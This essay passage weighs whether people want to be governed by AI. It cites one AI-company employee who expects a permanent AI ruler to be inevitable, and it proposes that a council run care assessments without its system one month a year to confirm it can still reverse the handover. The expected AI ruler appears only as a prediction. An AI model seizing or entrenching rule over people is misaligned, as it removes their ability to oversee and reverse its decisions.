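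Much of the rest is a disagreement about facts. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says he expects a permanent AI ruler, hopefully a benevolent one. He doesn't want this, but he thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence and that human extinction would be worse. He might agree with Altman about what people should value and disagree only about what they can still prevent. If so, his prediction isn't evidence about whether people want to be governed by AI. None of the executives in the November dispute defended handing government to AI either.

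The comparison with self-driving cars works only where people agree on the goal. Almost everyone wants fewer deaths per mile, but Ruth's mother and her neighbours might disagree about whether a good care system gives a little help to everyone or a lot to the people who need it most.

The council can test whether it could still take the decisions back. For one month a year, its staff could assess every new application without the system. Assessments would be slow and expensive that month, and some people would probably wait longer for a carer. But if the staff couldn't manage it, the residents would know that they now had little choice but to vote to keep the system.
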